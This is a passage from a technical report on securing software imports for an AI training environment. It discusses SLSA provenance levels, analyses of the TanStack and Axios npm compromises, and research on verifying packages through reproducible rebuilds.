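At SLSA Level 2, nobody can change the artifact or the record after the build without breaking the signature, which stops an attacker from swapping the file. The build itself is less secure. The platform needs some control to stop a project's code from tampering with the record, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. The control is meant to deter people who would risk their job or prosecution by evading it.

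At Level 3, the platform must generate or verify every field except the artifact's name and digest, and the record must include all the external settings. Forging a record then takes an exploit that SLSA describes as beyond most adversaries, but SL5 is meant to resist attackers who are more capable than most. Level 3 also does not protect against someone who controls the platform, such as a malicious employee, because that person can produce a false record with a genuine signature.

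The record has no field for its SLSA level. The verifier gets the level from the list that the staff prepared, so the level is only as reliable as the assessment of the platform. SLSA recommends regular assessments with published results, but it gives an example in which a small team certifies its own platform. If staff doubt a platform's claim to Level 3, they can credit it with only Level 2.

### The isolation rules

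Three of the Level 3 rules matter most to a gate:

- A build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses. A cache stores files such as downloaded packages so that later builds run faster. Suppose that rowferry's release job shares a cache with a job that tests changes proposed by strangers. A stranger could plant a modified package in the cache, and the release job would use it. Under the SLSA rule, the output has to be the same whether or not the build uses the cache.
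- A build must not have access to the platform's signing secrets. Code that can reach them can sign a false record for any file.
- A build must not influence a later build. The platform has to create a new environment each time, so malware from one build can't wait on the machine for the next release.

Two further rules require that builds running at the same time not affect each other, and that the record include remote access to a running build as a setting. In May 2026, the attackers who compromised the TanStack libraries exploited a platform that lacked all three protections in the list.

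These rules keep outsiders from interfering with a well-intentioned build, but rowferry's maintainers can still write a careless one. For example, a Level 3 build may download a tool from an unreliable website or send part of the work to a machine outside the platform's control.

### How a GitHub project reaches Level 3

npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, according to SLSA, and GitHub's *Artifact attestations* page gives the same level for the tool that rowferry uses. The reason lies in the signing procedure. The signing program runs inside the release job, and so do rowferry's build steps and every tool they download. Malicious code in that job can get at the same identity token and sign with it.

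A GitHub project can reach Level 3 by handing the build to a reusable workflow, a file of build instructions that many projects share. GitHub's documentation says that reusable workflows can isolate the build from the workflow that calls them, but this depends on how the shared workflow is written. If it runs rowferry's build code in the same job that signs the record, that code can still reach the token. If it restores files from a cache that other jobs can write to, it breaks the first isolation rule. Staff have to read the shared workflow before they accept that it meets Level 3.

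The arrangement moves trust from rowferry's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow. An attacker who takes over that workflow could create false records for every project that uses it, but the gate's staff can examine one workflow thoroughly instead of reading hundreds of release jobs. An organisation that applies RAND's benchmark for SL4, SLSA Level 3, will need this arrangement because default npm provenance doesn't qualify.

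When a project calls a shared workflow from another repository, the signing certificate lists that workflow as the signer and the project's own repository in a separate field, as Santos-Grueiro explains. The verifier has to be set to check both. If it checks only the signer, it will accept any project that calls the same workflow, including one an attacker has just created.

### What went missing with Level 4

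Version 0.1 of SLSA, an early draft, had a fourth level with much stricter conditions. SLSA's *Requirements* for that version included:

- agreement by two trusted people on every change to the source;
- a hermetic build, which declares all its inputs in advance by fixed references and runs without network access;
- no user settings beyond the location of the source and the starting point of the build;
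- a complete list of dependencies in the provenance, including the initial state of the machine;
- a reproducible build, or a justification for why the project can't provide one;
- rare, logged access to the platform, with approval from more than one person, and a second administrator's consent before anyone overrides the guarantees.

Version 1.0 dropped this level and all the source requirements, and kept three build levels. Version 1.2 brought back the source requirements as a separate Source Track, but the build and access conditions have not returned. When the SLSA project released version 1.0, it said it planned a Build Level 4, but version 1.2 still lists it only as a possible future addition. One obstacle is that a hermetic build requires substantial changes to the platform and to every project on it.

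The loss weakens protection against two of the attackers at the gate. Suppose a build hijacker replaces the packing tool that rowferry's build downloads. The old Level 4 barred a build from downloading a tool it hadn't declared, and it required the provenance to include a fixed reference to the tool the build did use, which staff could have compared with a good copy. A current Level 3 record may omit the tool altogether.

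The access conditions would have made it harder for someone working for the platform's operator to attack the platform, since one administrator could not have acted alone. Version 1.2 suggests a possible future track for how operators run their platforms, but for now whoever runs the gate has to ask the operator directly about access controls.

### Few packages have a record, and some records point to the wrong commit

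Most packages have no provenance to check. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, the Rust registry. Depending on the registry, between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation or, on crates.io, the registry's own record of the publishing workflow. Between 14.7% and 42.4% had no valid link to a source repository, so staff would struggle even to decide what provenance to expect for those packages.

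Santos-Grueiro found Sigstore-signed provenance on 51.4% of the popular npm packages in his samples and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones. His figures are higher partly because he included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes abandoned packages, and those rarely adopt new practices. A gate for a training cluster mostly handles popular, active libraries, so the share of its packages with provenance is probably closer to his figures. The gate still needs another way to judge the many packages without a record.

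Even a genuine record can point to the wrong source. Many projects use a release program that edits the version number, commits the edit and then publishes. If rowferry did this, the workflow would start from commit A, the program would create commit B, and the archive would come from B. The provenance record would list A, because A triggered the build. A reviewer who read A would have read slightly different code from what the engineer installs.

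The commit named in a valid provenance record is not always the code in the package. Solarin and colleagues found this while investigating why packages with such records did not rebuild byte for byte. They identified 185 causes in 134 packages, and in 11 of them the rebuild had used a different commit from the original build. In another 38, a workflow step had altered the source before packing it, without necessarily committing the change. These counts come only from packages that had already failed to match, so they do not show how common the problem is overall.

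Usually the difference is one line with a version number. Staff can check this by comparing the recorded commit with the archive, and hold the release if anything else has changed. With compiled software, they can compare the two commits but cannot see directly which one produced the machine code.

### One signed verdict

A large training system may depend on hundreds of packages, each with several attestations. SLSA doubts that many organisations can check all of these for themselves. Its answer is the verification summary, a signed statement in which one trusted verifier gives its overall verdict on an artifact. After the gate's verifier has checked rowferry, it could issue this one:

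```
subject:             rowferry-2.4.1.tar.gz, sha256 5d0c...e91a
verifier:            software gate
resourceUri:         enclave package store, rowferry 2.4.1
policy:              enclave rules, version 7
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2
```

A machine in the enclave checks the summary's signature against the gate's key, matches the digest, and confirms that the statement is a verification summary from the right verifier. It then checks the resource, the result and the level. It no longer needs rowferry's provenance or any list of expected repositories.

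The resource named in the summary is the location from which the machine should fetch the file. Checking it matters because the same archive may have passed only the looser rules for experiments in the outer network. If the two package stores have different addresses, a machine in the enclave will reject a summary meant for the outer store.

A summary can also include a count of the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA level. In SLSA, an empty count means that the artifact has no dependencies, while a missing count means that the verifier makes no claim about them. Software that treats a missing count as empty could wrongly report that an artifact with unchecked dependencies has none.

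A vendor that doesn't want to reveal its suppliers or build process can have a third party examine the evidence and publish only a summary with the verdict. The customer then has to trust the third party's judgement as well as its signing key.

A summary doesn't protect against a compromised verifier. An insider who controls the gate's signing key can approve any file, and every machine in the enclave will install it. The format has an optional field for the digests of the attestations behind the verdict. If the verifier fills it in and the staff keep the original attestations on a separate system, an auditor can repeat the checks later and find an approval that the evidence doesn't support.

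## What do the checks show when an attacker hijacks a trusted build?

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages belonging to TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. The malicious versions had valid signatures, and their provenance records named TanStack's real repository and release workflow. A gate that checked signatures, log entries and expected provenance would have admitted them.

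### Three weaknesses

TanStack's *Postmortem*, which Tanner Linsley published the same day, traces the attack to three weaknesses. The attacker needed all of them.

- *A test job ran strangers' code.* Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. When someone proposed one to TanStack, an automatic job built the new code to measure how large the packages would become. GitHub ran that job with the standing of TanStack's own repository and didn't wait for a maintainer's approval.
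- *The test job and the release job shared a cache.* The attacker's code put modified files in the cache, and the release job later loaded them.
- *Any code in the release job could reach the job's identity token.* The job needed the token to publish to npm. Once the planted code was running in the same job, it could take the token and publish too.

Whoever wrote the test job had seen some of the danger and put the strangers' code in a separate part of the job with read-only permissions, but those permissions did not cover the cache.

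The attacker planted the files at 11:29 UTC, then emptied and closed the proposal two minutes later. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an ordinary fix from another contributor, which started the release job, and the first malicious versions reached npm at 19:20. Another merge a minute after the first started a second release job, which loaded the same cache and published the rest at 19:26. The attacker did not steal an npm password. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the entry for the attack in the US National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the release workflow did not change.

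### What a gate would have reported

Suppose that an engineer had asked for version 1.166.48 of TanStack's router-generator package that evening. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, prints the provenance record of that version. Ashish Kurmi works for StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build jobs. The gate's verifier would have returned these results:

| Check | Result for the malicious version |
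|---|---|
| Digest against the registry's | Match |
| Signature and certificate | Valid |
| Transparency log | Genuine entry |
| Repository | TanStack/router, as expected |
| Workflow | release.yml, as expected |
| Branch | main, as expected |
| Build machine | GitHub-hosted, as expected |

Pinning the repository's permanent ID would not have helped, because GitHub did issue the token to that repository. Reading the source would not have helped either, because the release job started from a legitimate change on the main branch, which never contained the attacker's code.

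The planted code broke the project's tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step and ended in failure. Packages from both runs appeared on npm anyway. The provenance record could not have included the failure, because the planted code published the second set of packages six seconds before the run ended. But the record does contain an invocation ID, and anyone who followed it to GitHub would have found a failed run.

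SLSA points out that the standard verification tools don't check a run's outcome, and that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. A gate can easily add this check. If run 7120, which built rowferry 2.4.1, did not succeed, the staff hold the release and ask why. They shouldn't refuse it outright, because a legitimate run can publish a package and then fail at a later step, such as posting the release notes.

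The check catches only careless attackers. TanStack's postmortem lists the broken tests among the things the project was lucky about, and says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. SLSA also says that an attacker with full control of the code inside a trusted build can produce a normal-looking provenance record.

The changes to the package's contents were easier to spot. Kurmi compared version 1.166.48 with the last clean release and found 124 files instead of 101, and an unpacked size of 3.2 megabytes instead of 0.9. One file of scrambled code at the top level accounted for most of the difference, although the package's settings listed only two folders to include. The package also had a new dependency, whose code came from the attacker's copy of TanStack's repository. Its address appeared to be in the original repository because GitHub makes commits from copies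 available under the original project's address. Staff who checked only the address would have taken the code for TanStack's.

Signatures and provenance records don't show any of this. Staff could have found it by unpacking the two releases and comparing their contents, without running either. They could also have found it by rebuilding the release on machines that had never loaded the planted cache, since the rebuilt copy would have lacked the extra file.

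### Who found it, and how soon

StepSecurity's automatic scanner flagged one of the malicious versions within minutes. According to Kurmi (2026), in *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, the scanner reacted to the scrambled code, the stray file, a script that ran on installation, and text patterns typical of credential theft. These are all features of the package's contents, and the scanner did not rely on provenance.

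TanStack's postmortem says that outsiders detected the attack within 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. The timeline also credits the report to a researcher with the username carlini, but the GitHub issue, *Several npm latest releases are compromised* (ashishkurmi, 2026), shows that Kurmi opened it and carlini commented. TanStack had no alerts of its own and learned of the attack from these reports.

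Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm doesn't let maintainers delete versions that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to delete them, and people could still install the malware in the meantime.

The malware was a worm. It stole credentials from each machine that installed it and used them to publish infected versions of other packages, more than 170 by SLSA's count. Kurmi's list includes a release of mistralai, the Python library of the AI company Mistral, so the harm extended beyond web developers. Months later, in September, the security company CrowdSec said that someone had used a GitHub token linked to the attack to copy about 170 of its private repositories, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*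 (2026) found that the intruders had reached the company's GitHub environment but no customer production systems.

### Did the attack defeat SLSA Level 3?

Kurmi's longer report says the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and calls this the first documented npm worm to produce validly attested malicious packages. Several other reports also called the attestations Level 3. The SLSA project replied that the attestations were cryptographically valid but that the build met only Level 2, and that Level 3 isolation would have blocked the poisoned cache.

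SLSA is right about the label, since the level depends on the platform and not on anything in the record.

The correction matters in practice, though less than it may seem. A gate that applied RAND's SL4 benchmark and counted npm's provenance as Level 2 would have refused the malicious versions, but it would also have refused every genuine TanStack release with the same kind of provenance. The engineers would have been safe because they couldn't use TanStack at all, and the staff would have learned nothing about what was wrong with the malicious files.

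I think SLSA is right that Level 3 would have stopped the attack at its source, at least by the route this attacker took, because the planted files could reach the release job only through the cache.

The protection comes from the cache rule, however, and a project can fail to follow it while appearing to do everything else. If TanStack had moved its signing into a shared workflow, GitHub's usual path to Level 3, but had still loaded the same cache during the build, the planted code could not have reached the signing identity. It could still have altered the files before the separate job signed them, and the malicious package would then have come with a record from a builder that many gates credit with Level 3.

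Level 3 also leaves other routes into a build open. If a project's own instructions call for a tool that an attacker has compromised, such as the scanner Trivy in the LiteLLM case, a Level 3 platform will still run the tool, isolate it from other builds and sign an accurate record of the result. SLSA does not cover unsafe settings for when a job starts, which first let the attacker into TanStack's repository.

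### When a thief publishes by hand

Provenance checks work better against stolen credentials, as long as the project was already publishing provenance. On 31 March 2026, attackers hijacked Axios, a JavaScript library with 101 million downloads a week. According to the lead maintainer's post-mortem, quoted by Solar Designer (2026) on the oss-security mailing list, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing chat workspace and then to a video meeting, and got him to install a program that gave them control of his computer. They used his npm credentials to publish version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. When users reported the problem on GitHub, the attackers used his account to delete the reports. npm removed both versions at 03:15.

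VentureBeat (2026) reports that earlier 1.x releases of Axios had come from GitHub Actions with provenance attached. The malicious release, 1.14.1, had none, and StepSecurity lists the missing attestation among six signs that the release was malicious. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noticed another sign, which was that the project's GitHub page had no matching release. A gate that had kept the provenance evidence for 1.14.0 would have quarantined 1.14.1 on arrival.

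npm published it all the same, because the maintainer's credentials still worked alongside the automated workflow. Accounts differ on how far Axios had moved to trusted publishing. VentureBeat says that the 1.x releases already used it, while Willison pointed to an open request to adopt it. Whichever is right, adopting a safer way to publish doesn't protect a project that leaves the old way open.

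Thieves stole LiteLLM's publishing token, but this is a weaker example because the project's earlier releases had no provenance to compare with. PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing, so a release uploaded with a stolen token should now lack the expected provenance, which anyone who checks could see.

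### What GitHub and npm changed

GitHub summarised its countermeasures on 28 July 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes which of them apply automatically. Four bear on the steps of the TanStack attack:

| Step in the attack | Change | Automatic? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test job ran a stranger's code | GitHub's standard step for fetching source no longer fetches outsiders' code in the situations attackers most often exploit | Yes, unless a project opts out | Stops the attack at the start |
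| The test job wrote to the release job's cache | Jobs started by untrusted events can read the cache but not write to it | Yes | Stops the planted files from reaching the release job |
| Planted code used the release job's token to publish | Staged publishing holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor | No | Holds the malicious versions for a person to judge |
| The package ran code on installation | npm version 12 turns off install scripts and dependencies fetched from code repositories | Yes, for users of version 12 | Stops this malware from running on installation |

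The attacker needed every weakness, so either of the first two changes would have stopped the attack. The cache change is narrower than SLSA's rule because it restricts only jobs that outsiders can start. A job that a maintainer starts can still write to the cache, and that job may be running a compromised tool.

None of the changes stopped other code in the release job from reaching the token. Staged publishing adds an approval step outside the job, in case the job is compromised. TanStack's postmortem had criticized the lack of review for individual releases once a project has set up trusted publishing. A maintainer asked to approve 42 packages from a failed run would have had good reason to stop. But staged publishing is optional, and InfoQ describes its adoption as uneven.

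GitHub is also testing a firewall that logs a job's outgoing connections. It would have recorded the connection that published the malicious packages, but that connection went to npm, where a release job is supposed to connect.

Another change freezes high-impact npm accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. It is aimed at account theft and would not have stopped the TanStack attack. In an online discussion summarised by InfoQ, some developers argued that npm should let authors sign their own packages, as Linux distributions have long done. Others replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. The proposal has some merit, because the TanStack malware would have lacked a signature from a key that the build couldn't reach. It would have helped less with Axios, where the attackers controlled the maintainer's computer and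 could have used any key stored there.

### Attacks since July

On 4 August an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's GitHub account put malware into keyv, a storage library, and eight related packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*. That wave hit more than 1,300 npm packages (TechRadar, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*). Another wave hit 639 versions of 323 packages around @antv, a set of charting libraries, according to an analysis by the security company Qualys cited in Trent's *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (2026). These totals measure how far the malware spread, not whether provenance checks would have caught it.

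Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found ten malicious versions of the OpenAPI React Query Codegen package on 28 August, all with valid provenance. The same family of malware reached Tensorlake's npm package in October, according to Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026).

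The clearest later case is GHAPPIER, a malicious program that the security company CloudSEK found in the npm package dforge-mcp. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September, edited the release workflow so that it would publish without anyone's involvement, and let it run. The first malicious release was broken, but the second was the package's latest version for 35 minutes.

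The provenance was valid and accurate. It listed the correct repository and workflow, along with the attacker's own commit. GitHub had built source that the attacker had changed, whereas at TanStack the source was clean and the build was compromised. Level 3 isolation and GitHub's new limits on outsiders' code would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker was using an account that had permission to change the project. Staged publishing might have held the release if the attacker could not also pass the maintainer's second login check.

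Because the record accurately names the commit, staff can list everything that changed since the previous release's commit. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow, and a gate can apply a similar rule to the packages it imports. If rowferry's release.yml differs between 2.4.0 and 2.4.1, the staff hold the new version until someone has read the change and asked the maintainers about it through a channel other than the GitHub account that made it.

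## Can rebuilding from source expose a compromised build?

In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells network monitoring software, sent its customers updates that contained a backdoor. Attackers had installed malware on the company's build server. When the server built the monitoring product, the malware swapped in an altered source file, then restored the original when the build finished. SolarWinds signed the result with its own key, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it. The signature was valid, and anyone who read the source in the company's repository would have found nothing wrong.

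Building the same source on a machine that the attackers didn't control would have produced a different file from the compromised release. After the attack, SolarWinds redesigned its process to build each release in parallel in separate environments and compare the results, so an attacker would have to alter every build in the same way to avoid detection. Customers could not have run the comparison themselves because SolarWinds does not publish its source code, but anyone can do so for an open-source library such as rowferry.

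### What a match shows

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always give byte-for-byte the same artifact. A rebuilder is a party that uses this property to check somebody else's artifact. For rowferry 2.4.1, a rebuilder would:

1. find out which commit the release came from and which tools the maintainers used to pack it;
2. fetch that commit, and install those tools, on a clean machine that has no connection with the project;
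3. run the build;
4. compute the digest of the new archive and compare it with the digest of the published one.

If the digests match, the published archive contains exactly what that source and those tools produce. Staff who read the source at that commit have then read the code the engineer will install.

Rebuilding from source works against four of the six attackers. The rebuild won't match an archive substituted by a file swapper, or one that a credential thief built on their own machine. It also exposes a build hijacker, unless the same malicious code gets into the rebuild. Solarin and colleagues point out that recent attacks on npm and PyPI have involved both hijacked builds and stolen credentials, and that in each the published file differed from the reviewed source. Rebuilding helps most against the platform attacker because it happens elsewhere, while signatures and provenance records,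 at every SLSA level, are only as trustworthy as the platform that issues them.

The rebuilder can still use the provenance record to find the commit. At worst, a false record could point the rebuilder to a malicious commit, and staff can inspect that commit and check whether it belongs to the project's main line.

Rebuilding from source does not expose malicious code that a maintainer put in the source, because the rebuilt software contains the same code. An insider who decides what enters the secure environment can also ignore the result.

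A mismatch is harder to interpret. It may indicate an attack, but far more often the rebuilder failed to reproduce some harmless detail of the original build.

### Why honest builds differ

Holger Levsen has worked on reproducible builds for the Linux distribution Debian since 2014. The slides for his May 2026 talk, Levsen (2026), *reproduce.debian.net*, have a list of common causes of difference. It has the word "timestamps" six times, then "build paths" twice, then everything else. This table adds two more frequent causes and shows how each could affect rowferry:

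| Cause | Effect on rowferry | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The archive stores the time at which somebody last changed each file | Give the tools one fixed time, normally that of the commit, through a setting named SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| Build paths | A generated file contains the folder where the build ran | Build in the same folder every time, or strip the path |
| File order | The packing tool adds files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the list first |
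| Tool versions | A newer packing tool writes its own version number into the archive | Record the exact versions and install the same ones |

The tool Diffoscope unpacks two artifacts and shows where they differ, down to individual lines in the files inside. Disorderfs is a file system that deliberately changes the order in which it lists files, so developers can find out early whether a build depends on that order.

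Timestamps dominate Levsen's list partly because Debian builds its packages on its own machines and records the tool versions it used. On the open registries, maintainers build however they like, so missing information about tool versions matters more. Among the 185 causes of difference that Solarin and colleagues identified, the most common (47 cases) was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, the maintainers of tidesurf, a Python package, had built version 0.2.1 with version 3.2.3 of the translator Cython, but the rebuild fetched 3.2.6, which generated slightly different code. The difference was innocent and arose because the project had never fixed the Cython version. Another 28 cases came from files that a project's release workflow generated but the standard build command did not.

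### Debian makes reproducibility a condition

Debian collects packages for its next release, code-named forky, in an area called testing. On 9 May 2026, the software that moves packages into testing began to block new packages that independent machines can't reproduce, as well as packages already in testing that used to be reproducible but no longer are (Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*).

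Levsen lists gaps in the rule. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay, since the team doesn't yet consider the problem serious enough to remove them. Maintainers can ask for an exception, and the team can ignore the results for some types of processor. Gevers wrote in a follow-up message that he hopes the number of exceptions will fall.

On the day the rule took effect, Levsen reported that 97.2% of forky's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs reproduced, with 512 source packages still failing. The figure was 98.3% for packages that run on any processor and about 91% for two less common processor types. Among security updates to the current stable release, 82.7% of the PC packages reproduced. Only 15 source packages caused the failures, but a gate that accepted only reproduced packages would block some security fixes, which are the updates needed most urgently.

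Debian's rebuilder tries to copy the original build. When one of Debian's machines builds a package, it writes a file listing the version of every tool present. The rebuilder reads that list, installs the same versions, builds the package, and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes.

Debian has for years run a different test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions and compares the results. This finds builds whose output changes with the conditions, but it doesn't check the file that users install, so malware on Debian's build machines would not affect the outcome. Gevers acknowledges that some people call the newer test easy, but says it covers what matters to users.

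A program named repro-threshold can already make a Debian system install only packages that a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work. In the demonstration, the program stops each download and requests a signed attestation from two rebuilders. It installs a package only if all its dependencies also pass. Levsen's example system had 60 unreproduced packages out of 2,268, so anyone who turns the rule on today needs a list of exceptions.

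Such a rule is only as reliable as the rebuilders. Levsen knows of five or six for Debian, and he asks his audience to set up more so that nobody has to rely on him alone.

Debian has an advantage over the registries because it centrally controls how packages get built. In 2024, 93% of rebuilds were byte-identical in Nix, a package system that describes every build and its inputs in a fixed form.

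### What happens with Python packages

Rowferry comes from PyPI, where maintainers build their own releases. Like most Python projects, it publishes each release as both a source archive, which the gate has been examining, and a wheel, a ready-to-install archive that most users get by default. Python developer Brett Cannon notes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026) that neither format records which commit the file came from. A wheel has a place to list the tools that built it, but a source archive doesn't.

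Cannon also warns against assuming that pure-Python wheels are safe. An attacker who has compromised the tool that packs a wheel can use it to add code, which is how the build hijacker gets into rowferry.

Dietrich, White and colleagues (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, measured how well rebuilding currently works on PyPI. They took up to five recent releases of each package on a ranked list of 2,500 well-regarded packages, drawn up on 7 May 2026. They removed every release that contained compiled code, which left 10,449 releases of 2,130 packages. Then they ran two automatic rebuilding tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, on all of them.

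| Stage | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases tried | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| The rebuild produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| The wheel matched the published one byte for byte | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| The source code matched the published wheel's | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| The wheels were equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of those with matching source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with matching source) |

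About one in ten releases produced a byte-identical wheel when rebuilt. Normalisation rewrites both wheels into a standard form before comparing them, to remove harmless differences. The percentages in the last row are much higher, but they exclude every release that had already failed. Of all 10,449 releases, 34% passed with macaron and 42% with oss-rebuild.

Most failures happened before any builds could be compared. In 42% of macaron's failures, the tool couldn't identify the repository or commit. Some of oss-rebuild's failures had trivial causes. For example, it failed on 343 releases because it looked for a folder in the published wheel under a slightly wrong name, such as one beginning with "Pygments" when the wheel had "pygments".

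The provenance record for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a testing library, pointed to the wrong commit in the way that the section on provenance described. Macaron followed the record and produced version 1.5.1. (Macaron's developers have since fixed this.)

LiteLLM's malicious releases in March 2026 did not match their source, so a rebuild would in principle have exposed them. But a gate that used oss-rebuild or macaron might have got an error message, as it would for a good release of the same package. In the sample, oss-rebuild could not rebuild one LiteLLM release because it didn't support the project's packing tool, and macaron failed on another because it couldn't get the required version of a build tool.

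To find the commit to rebuild from, most tools look for a tag that matches the version number. Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tested this on 2,984 popular PyPI packages and found that it works for about 85% of them, according to Reproducible Builds. Their alternative ignores tags and searches the project's history for the commit whose files match the release. For the remaining 15%, it cut the number of commits someone would have to inspect from 10.3 million to under 65,000.

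Rebuilding takes little computing time. Dietrich and colleagues' rebuilds took about 24 days on one Apple computer, or less than two minutes per attempt. A gate with a few hundred packages to check would need far more staff time than computing time, because a rule that flagged every file that wasn't byte-identical would flag more than four rebuilds in five. Dietrich and colleagues expect engineers who get that many false alarms to stop reading them.

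### How close is close enough?

Solarin and colleagues looked at a wider range of software: the latest releases of 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and crates.io, including some with compiled code. They sort the results of a rebuild into tiers:

- *Byte-identical*: the two files have the same digest.
- *Content-identical*: the archives contain the same files with the same contents, and differ only in wrapping, such as timestamps, file order or compression.
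- *Code-identical*: the remaining differences lie in a fixed list of files and fields that the researchers consider non-executable, such as documentation and generated package descriptions.
- *Behaviourally equivalent*: the code differs, but analysis shows that it does the same thing. Solarin and colleagues did not attempt this one, because no reliable analysis exists for arbitrary software.

They count any of the first three as verified.

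Accepting the second tier at a gate hardly weakens security, because an attacker can do little with the order of files in an archive. Staff who want to be certain can install from the rebuilt copy.

The third tier gives weaker assurance. The list of ignorable files for PyPI includes METADATA, which names a package's dependencies, and installers download the dependencies listed there. An attacker could therefore bring in a malicious dependency by changing only that file. The list also includes generated files named `_version.py`, which normally hold only a version number. Python runs these files whenever a program imports them, so an attacker can put code there if a comparison skips them entirely. Solarin and colleagues treat a code-identical result as evidence that the package came from its source, not as proof that every ignored difference is safe.

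Dietrich and colleagues' program, daleq4py, is stricter on both points. It puts dependency lists into a standard form and still compares them, so an extra dependency would show up. It compares the code in every Python file after removing comments and layout. It ignores the name and version of the packing tool only if that tool is on a trusted list. Its rules are short enough for a person to review, though nobody has checked them by machine. For rowferry, staff could use a tool like this and read any remaining differences.

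Solarin and colleagues' results for packages without provenance were:

| Registry | Rebuild finished | Verified, of those that finished | Verified, of all tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Even these figures make the registries look better than they are, because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository. However, the rebuilding program used only each registry's standard build commands, and a person who studied one project could often do better.

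The researchers had trouble reproducing published packages because they did not know exactly how the originals had been built. Their own builds were consistent: when they built the same package twice, the results were byte-identical in at least 93% of cases on every registry. Crates.io did best partly because its packages include the commit they came from, and Cannon wants PyPI to add a similar record. He thinks packaging tools could write it automatically, with no extra work for maintainers. Companies that already rebuild packages could then report their successes to PyPI, which could display them beside the file.

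### How much does provenance help a rebuilder?

Rebuilds of packages with provenance succeeded much more often in the study. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, compared with 50.9% for packages without provenance, and 73.2% of the finished rebuilds verified, compared with 52.9%. These differences alone don't show that the provenance records caused the better results.

To test whether the provenance records themselves helped, Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the packages that had them while ignoring the records, guessing the commit as they had for the other packages. Using the records raised the share of packages verified by only 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on crates.io, and lowered it by 0.9 on RubyGems. When both groups relied on guesswork, the share verified was still 16.5 to 39.9 points higher for packages with provenance than for those without. Projects that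 adopt provenance tend to have tidier builds in the first place.

A gate should therefore not rely on a provenance record for everything a rebuild needs. Re-running the project's own release workflow doesn't fill the gap either. The researchers tried that on 210 packages from npm and crates.io, and it improved the result for five.

A project's choice of packaging tool can make its rebuilds easier to verify. On PyPI, wheels that maintainers made with hatchling, a newer tool, often matched their rebuilds with little or no normalisation, while those made with the oldest method could rarely be verified. Rowferry's maintainers could make every future check easier by changing a few lines in their settings.

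Using more than one rebuilding program also raises the odds of verifying a package. Of 600 widely used packages, Solarin and colleagues' program verified 331, oss-rebuild verified 158, and the two together verified 61%.

Older software is harder to rebuild. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, checks whether an app is reproducible when it publishes it. Nanni and colleagues retested 18,904 app versions that had passed this check, some of them from 2018. Only 83% still built, and most of the failures happened because a dependency had disappeared from the internet. Of the versions that built, 94% still matched the published app, so about 78% passed overall. Staff who want to repeat a check on rowferry 2.4.1 in three years should rebuild it now and keep copies of every tool and dependency the build used.

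### Compiled code and containers

Dietrich and colleagues excluded 1,731 releases, 14% of their sample, because they contained compiled code, which neither tool rebuilds. Solarin and colleagues included compiled packages and found that they verified far less often than pure-Python ones. The contents of a compiled package depend on the exact compiler, its settings and the type of machine, and cleaning up the archive does not remove those differences.

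This is a problem for a training cluster because PyTorch, NumPy and most of the other libraries that do the heavy computation consist largely of compiled code. A rebuild would also be most useful for these packages, because few people can read machine code.

Container images are even harder to reproduce. An image packs a program with the operating-system files it needs, and engineers often deliver training software in this form. Oreofe Solarin, the lead researcher on the study of registries, also tested 2,000 GitHub projects with instructions for building an image. According to Reproducible Builds, only 56% of them built at all. Of those that did, 2.7% were reproducible with the default settings, and changing the settings raised the total to about 21%.

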